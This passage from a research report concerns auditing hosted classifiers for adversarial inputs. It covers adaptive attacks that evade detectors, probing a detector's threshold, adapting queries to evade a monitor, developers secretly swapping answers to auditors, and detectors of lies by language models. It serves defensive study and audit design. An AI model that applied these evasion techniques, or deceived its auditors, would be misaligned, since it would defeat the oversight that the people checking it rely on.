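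The verifier's results pass Tramèr's check. On CIFAR-10, the classifier is right on about 93% of clean images and the verifier stops about 43% of attacks, so the reduction would give a classifier with roughly 40% accuracy at 4/255. That accuracy is unremarkable, since Han and colleagues' adversarially trained VGG19 keeps about 37% against AutoAttack at twice that budget, going by the attack success rates they report.

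### Which recent detectors have faced an adaptive attacker?

The table covers eight detectors from 2025 and 2026.

| Detector | Adaptive test by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PID | Han and colleagues | AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.581 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.985 to 0.793 on ImageNet |
| Verifier | Vashagh and Razavi-Far | 51–58% of attacks passed at 8/255, and 38–96% with an ℓ2 budget of 3.0 |
| GraphRectify | Vashagh and Razavi-Far | Average AUROC of 0.877 after adapting to a new model |
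| AdvScan | Paul and Zuzak | No input both fooled the model and passed, but the attacker only weakened an ordinary attack |
| GWAD | Park and colleagues | Detection fell to 0.12% or less when the attacker added harmless queries; a modified version restored it to over 99% |
| A4D | None reported | – |
| RTD-Guard | None reported | – |
| FeatureLens | None in the main text | – |

The detectors' designers ran all five tests themselves. The designers of the thirteen defences from 2020 also ran adaptive tests, but outsiders still circumvented all thirteen defences. A stronger attack can only lower these detection figures, so they are best read as upper limits.

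PID's results depend heavily on how the model it protects was trained. The figures in the table are for ordinary classifiers. For adversarially trained ones, the adaptive attack lowered PID's AUROC from 0.997 to 0.872 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.962 to 0.860 on ImageNet. Such classifiers are also harder to fool. Ordinary PGD at 8/255 succeeded on every image that the normally trained CIFAR-10 model had classified correctly, but on only 45% for the adversarially trained one. An auditor doesn't choose how the provider trains its model, so PID may have to protect an ordinary classifier, which is the less favourable case.

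Han and colleagues gave equal weight to misleading the examined model and misleading the auxiliary model, and tried no other balance in their main experiments. Bryniarski and colleagues found that this kind of attack can overshoot on one goal, so a better-balanced one might lower the AUROC further.

GraphRectify's 0.877 is surprisingly high, given that Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained it on ordinary PGD inputs that were not designed to evade the detector. In *Learning to Verify*, the linear classifier on activations had an AUROC between 0.03 and 0.37 when attacked directly, and the verifier's performance collapsed without adaptive training. Perhaps the graph network is harder to fool, or the attacks in the GraphRectify experiments were less effective. An independent test would help settle this.

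There is little basis for estimating how A4D, RTD-Guard or FeatureLens would do against an attacker who knows about them. Krakover and colleagues tested A4D with seven attacks, all aimed at the classifier. Zhu and colleagues allow their attacker to query the text classifier but don't test one who knows about RTD-Guard. Yang and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner's 2017 results and Tramèr's reduction, but the attacks in their main experiments don't target FeatureLens. The near-perfect scores of RTD-Guard and FeatureLens are evidence about attackers who don't know about the detector.

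### Does it help to keep the detector secret?

An outsider's detector has an advantage over the detectors in these tests because an auditor can run it privately and never disclose which inputs raised an alarm. The attacker may not know which method the auditor uses, what the threshold is or which clean images the auditor used to set it. Han and colleagues describe an attacker with full knowledge of the model and the detector as an idealised case, and many real attackers know less.

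Some detectors also give an attacker no gradient to follow. FeatureLens can use XGBoost, whose decision trees produce a score that changes in jumps, so a tiny change to an image usually leaves the score unchanged. A detector that reads hardware signals depends on a physical measurement that the attacker may be unable to compute or see. UniGuard, one such detector, stopped almost all the inputs that Yan and colleagues adapted to evade it.

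A defender can make a detector less predictable by adding fresh noise or picking one of several auxiliary models at random each time it checks an input. Suppose a randomised detector catches a particular adversarial input 90% of the time. An attacker who submits it once has a 10% chance of getting through. Ten attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 65%, but the attacker would set off an average of nine alarms for every input that passed. Randomness is much more useful if somebody acts on the first alarm.

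Little of a typical detector is secret, which is one reason not to rely on secrecy. CLIP, ELECTRA and the ImageNet version of ViT-L/16 are free to download, and the papers include A4D's ten prompts and RTD-Guard's default settings. An attacker doesn't have the 200 clean images an auditor uses to compute A4D's weights. But Krakover and colleagues say that 200 images are enough for a stable estimate, so an attacker with 200 similar images should get nearly the same weights.

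An approximate copy of the detector may be enough, because adversarial inputs often transfer from one model to another. Carlini and Wagner also considered an attacker who knows how a detector works but doesn't have its trained weights. The attacker can train a similar detector and prepare inputs against it, much as Papernot and colleagues did with a substitute classifier. This also gets around the lack of a gradient, since the copy can be a neural network even if the original is a set of decision trees.

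Keeping the threshold secret does little to help once an attack has pushed the scores far enough. The low-confidence detector in *Learning to Verify* had an AUROC of 0.027 on CIFAR-10 under direct attack, so it nearly always scored attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. With an AUROC that low, even a threshold that flagged half of all clean images, which is more than a defender could tolerate, would catch at most 5.4% of these attacks.

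A detector is also harder to keep secret if attackers can see its decisions. When a service rejects flagged inputs, each rejection reveals some information about the detector, and repeated probing can gradually expose its threshold. The service can monitor for probing, but Feng and colleagues showed that attackers can adapt their queries to evade a monitor. In a federation that trains one detector jointly, a dishonest participant receives a copy and doesn't have to infer how it works.

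An auditor can still keep secret the parts that are easy to replace, such as the clean images, the threshold and the choice of auxiliary model. To measure how much this helps, researchers would need to test an attacker who knows the method but has to guess those parts. The adaptive attacker in PID's experiments had both models, so the drop to 0.581 doesn't show how well PID would do with an auxiliary model the attacker didn't expect.

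## What stands in the way of using a detector in an audit?

An auditor who works through an API can often show that a suspect input is unusual. Proving that somebody attacked the model takes further evidence, which the provider or its customer usually holds.

Suppose an online marketplace uses a hosted image classifier to sort product photographs, and blocks any listing the classifier labels "weapon". Moderators have found 400 photographs of guns that the classifier labelled as something harmless, such as "power drill". The marketplace suspects that sellers altered them. It gives an auditor an API account, the 400 suspect photographs and 200 clean ones from ordinary listings.

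### Getting the original files

The auditor first needs the exact files that the classifier received. Websites often shrink and recompress uploads, which can weaken a perturbation. If an attack moved each pixel value up or down by 8, independently at random, shrinking the photograph to a quarter of its width and height would average blocks of 16 pixels and reduce the typical change to 8/√16 = 2.

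The auditor can send each stored file to the API again and compare the answer with the one in the marketplace's log. If a file was once labelled "power drill" and is now labelled "weapon", either the processing damaged the attack or the provider changed the model. Sending the original upload would help show which. If the marketplace has deleted its originals, the auditor has no remedy, and the absence of an alarm is little evidence that a file is clean. The clean photographs need the same processing as the suspect ones.

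### Querying the service

PID checks the classifier's label against a second model and needs one query per photograph, or 600 in all. The random-perturbation method needs 30,600. If the provider allows 1,000 queries a day, PID takes less than a day, while the random-perturbation method takes a month. The auditor can ask for a higher limit, and for written permission so that the provider doesn't mistake the audit for an attack.

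Many services round their scores or return only a label. Rounding creates ties, which weaken any test based on ranking. If 12 of the 200 clean photographs tie for the highest score, a suspect photograph with the same score gets a conformal p-value of 13/201, or 6.5%, even if its unrounded score was far higher. PID avoids this because it takes only the label from the service and computes its score locally.

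Some services give different answers to the same input. If a service has two possible answers and gives the less common one 10% of the time, two identical queries disagree 18% of the time. A detector that compares altered copies of an input could wrongly flag this disagreement as an attack. Taking the majority of five answers for each input cuts the disagreement to 1.7% but requires five times as many queries. For language models, a better remedy is to control the temperature, the setting that determines how random the answers are. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes API access as the minimum for outside assessors, preferably with control over settings such as temperature.

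A provider may also replace the model during the audit without notice. If the provider doesn't offer a fixed version, the auditor can send the same clean photographs at the start and end and compare the labels. If an update changed 2% of all answers, 50 photographs would reveal it 64% of the time and 200 would reveal it 98% of the time. The auditor can also send clean and suspect photographs in random order, so that an update affects both groups alike.

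*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that an auditor with black-box access can't study a system's hidden filters separately from the rest of the system. The service might, for example, smooth every upload or run a second check on anything that resembles a weapon. Unless the provider offers an account without filters, the auditor's findings apply only to the service as a whole.

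The provider could recognise the auditor's account and treat it differently. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether an auditor could tell when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and a network to spot the swapped answers. With labels alone, the network's AUROC stayed at about 0.50, which is chance level, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Sending some of the photographs through an ordinary customer account would at least show whether the auditor gets special treatment.

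### Testing without confirmed attacks

The clean photographs let the auditor set a false-alarm rate, but not measure the detection rate. To measure it, the auditor can create adversarial images by attacking a public classifier and send them to the API, where some will probably succeed. If the detector catches all of 20 successful attacks, the auditor can be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of successful attacks made in the same way. This figure doesn't cover other kinds of attack, or an attacker who knows about the detector.

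A more serious problem is that the marketplace's moderators picked the suspect photographs because the classifier was wrong about them. PID also reacts to ordinary mistakes, so it could flag most of the 400 even if nobody had altered any of them.

The auditor should therefore compare the suspected attacks with unaltered photographs of guns that the classifier also got wrong. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of the clean photographs, the auditor has only about ten mistakes of any kind, and the smallest p-value possible with ten examples is 1/11, or 9%. The marketplace may be able to supply more misclassified photographs from before the suspected attacks began. Otherwise the auditor can use A4D, which does not use the classifier's answer but misses many C&W and DeepFool attacks.

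### What does an alarm prove?

Suppose the auditor computes A4D's weights from 100 clean photographs and uses the second-highest score of the other 100 as the threshold. If the 400 suspect photographs were like the clean ones, the detector would flag about eight of them on average, and one auditor in twenty would have a threshold that flags about 19 or more. The detector would be unlikely to flag 60 by chance.

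The 60 alarms show that the suspect file differs from the clean set, but the cause could be harmless. For example, gun sellers may use older phones or an app that sharpens their pictures. If the auditor ran the same detector on all the marketplace's listings, where attacks are presumably rare, most alarms would be false.

An unaltered copy of a suspect photograph, perhaps from a manufacturer's website, would be much better evidence. The auditor could subtract one image from the other to see the change, then add random noise of the same size to 100 copies of the original. If the model labels the original and all 100 noisy copies "weapon" but the suspect version "power drill", the auditor can be 95% confident that random noise of that size causes an error less than 3% of the time. If ordinary compression and sharpening don't cause the error either, somebody probably computed the change to fool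 the model.

Even this wouldn't establish intent. The seller may have copied the picture from another listing without knowing about the change, and some privacy tools add computed perturbations to portraits to confuse face recognition. To find out who altered the image, investigators would need account records, upload times or the provider's query log. An alarm also doesn't establish that the image caused harm. The classifier may label an altered photograph correctly, or moderators may remove the listing before anybody buys the gun.

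### A record that another auditor can check

To repeat the finding, a second auditor would need:

- the original files, with a cryptographic hash of each to show that nobody has changed them since
- the clean photographs, an account of how the first auditor chose them, and a note of which ones set the threshold
- the detector's code and settings, the exact versions of any public models, and the threshold, with proof that the auditor fixed it before scoring the suspect file
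- every query and answer, with the time, account, settings and model version
- the scores of all the photographs, including those that raised no alarm
- the terms of access, including known filters and anything the provider withheld

Casper and colleagues argue that interpreting an audit properly requires knowing what access and methods the auditors had. With a record of both, a second auditor could recompute the A4D scores from the photographs and the PID scores from the stored labels. Checking the labels would require the same version of the classifier, which the provider may have retired. The marketplace can ask the provider in advance to keep that version.

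Publishing the whole record would expose sellers' photographs and give attackers the threshold and the clean set. The first auditor can instead publish the hashes and give the files to the second auditor in confidence.

### What would more access buy?

Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box access, first because there are far too many possible inputs to test. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, so they can miss rare failures, including those caused by adversarial inputs and backdoors. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Many black-box attacks are also slow ways to estimate gradients that an auditor with the weights could compute directly.

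They distinguish white-box access from "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about a system's development and use, such as code, training data and the results of internal tests. In the marketplace audit, each kind of access would help with a different obstacle:

| Additional access | What the auditor could do with it |
|---|---|
| Exact scores | Run feature squeezing or random perturbations, and rank inputs without ties |
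| Gradients | Test the detector on attacks against the classifier itself |
| A copy of the weights | Run white-box detectors on a version that no update can change |
| Code and records | Reproduce the resizing, study the filters and search earlier queries |
| Training data | Build a larger reference set |

Developers object that wider access could leak trade secrets or let outsiders misuse a model. Casper and colleagues quote Google's 2021 statement to the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated but take the risk of leaks seriously. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) also warns that wider access to weights or training systems could lead to catastrophic misuse or threaten national security.

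Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard. A secure API could let auditors run white-box analyses on the developer's servers without copying the weights. Auditors could work in secure rooms on the developer's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Contracts and laws could punish leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a secure API is hard to design, because some internal measurements could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. A developer should therefore be able to object to a request and have somebody else decide whether to allow it.

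*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives more weight to the strengths of black-box access. Such access carries fewer risks, works with any kind of model, and shows how the system behaves in practice. The paper treats it as the minimum for an informative audit but does not settle which audits need more access.

Goyal and colleagues' experiments suggest that the relative value of extra queries and access to the model's internals depends on the task. Extra queries helped more in estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. Access mattered most in detecting swapped answers. Access to the classifier's raw score raised the average AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06 and the first hidden layer by 0.05.

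In a third experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise lies by four language models. Detectors with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts had an average AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 for those with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. But even with full access and the most data, the AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar kinds of lie to 0.67 on new ones. They didn't test adversarial inputs, but detectors for these also tend to do worse on unfamiliar attacks, and access to a model's internals may not solve that problem.

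### A white-box comparison

Functional attribution, from Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, is a recent example of what an auditor could do with the weights. It tests whether a suspect input depends on the same parts of the model as trusted inputs do:

1. The auditor records the model's own label for every trusted and suspect image.
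2. A program changes the weights slightly 2,000 times, using another set of clean images to keep the model close to its original behaviour. After each change, it records every image's loss, measured against the label from step 1. It discards the first 250 results.
3. It computes the correlation between the loss records of every two images.
4. A mapping method called UMAP places images with strongly correlated records close together. An image's score is its average distance from the ten nearest trusted images.

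Suppose three changes to the weights give a trusted image losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. If a suspect image's losses are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the correlation between the two sets of losses is 1, because they rise and fall together. If its losses are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, the correlation is 0, so the model may be processing the two images differently.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues designed their method mainly to find backdoors, and they call their evidence on adversarial inputs preliminary. That evidence comes from only one model, a ResNet-18 classifier for CIFAR-10, on which the method's AUROC was 0.982 for PGD, 0.972 for AutoAttack, 0.888 for Square and 0.880 for FGSM.

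This version of the method needs all the suspect images at once, which suits an auditor with a file of 400. It may work less well if only a few of them are adversarial, because it probably relies partly on attacked images resembling one another. The auditor would also need more clean images. The backdoor experiments on CIFAR-10 used 2,500 trusted images and another 2,500 for step 2. Reducing the trusted set to 50 still gave an AUROC of 0.988, but that test covered only one backdoor.

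PID with CLIP averaged an AUROC of 0.984 on CIFAR-10 using only labels from the examined model. The attacks and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that access to the weights always improves detection. Functional attribution would be more useful if the auditor can't find a second model accurate enough for PID.

### What does the law require?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. This must include, "where appropriate", technical measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control adversarial examples. The article sets no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and "where appropriate" leaves room for argument over whether a particular system needs a detector.

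Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce the Act, access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and test data, as far as their task requires. They can get the source code only on a reasoned request, and only if they need it to check whether the system complies and have exhausted tests based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient. These provisions don't mention the model's weights or give any powers to an auditor hired by a customer.

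These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The marketplace's classifier would probably not count as high-risk, so its auditor would depend on the contract with the provider even after those dates.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues note that the law defines these narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a misclassified gun listing would be very unlikely to qualify.

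The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (AI 100-2) is voluntary guidance and doesn't set a standard that a detector must meet. It gives auditors common terms, so the marketplace's auditor could report suspected "evasion" and state how much the attacker probably knew, but using these terms doesn't make a finding more certain.

### Have embedded evaluators widened access?

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Until then, frontier AI systems had been largely closed to outsiders. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* described outside access to model internals, source code and training data as "highly limited".

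Anthropic has since given this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools. They can publish without prior approval, although Anthropic can redact some material, including certain details of model architecture. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish all of its safety information because some is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

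OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering model checkpoints (saved versions of the weights), source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Transluce can see only models and documents OpenAI has approved, and that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall short of the pledge.

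The terms also affect what evaluators can tell the public. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes negotiations in which both companies cited trade secrets in seeking significant control over publication, though both dispute parts of that account. Apollo's announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), says Apollo obtained the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Such an explanation would let readers judge whether evaluators found no problem because the model is safe or because they lacked access.

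The pledges have widened access for a few organisations that the developers chose, but an auditor with an ordinary API account has gained nothing from them. The four assignments at OpenAI mainly concern whether models behave as intended and whether the company's monitoring works, and none is specifically about detecting adversarial inputs. At Anthropic, the consultancy Accenture will test model safeguards, which could include their resistance to jailbreaks. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it.
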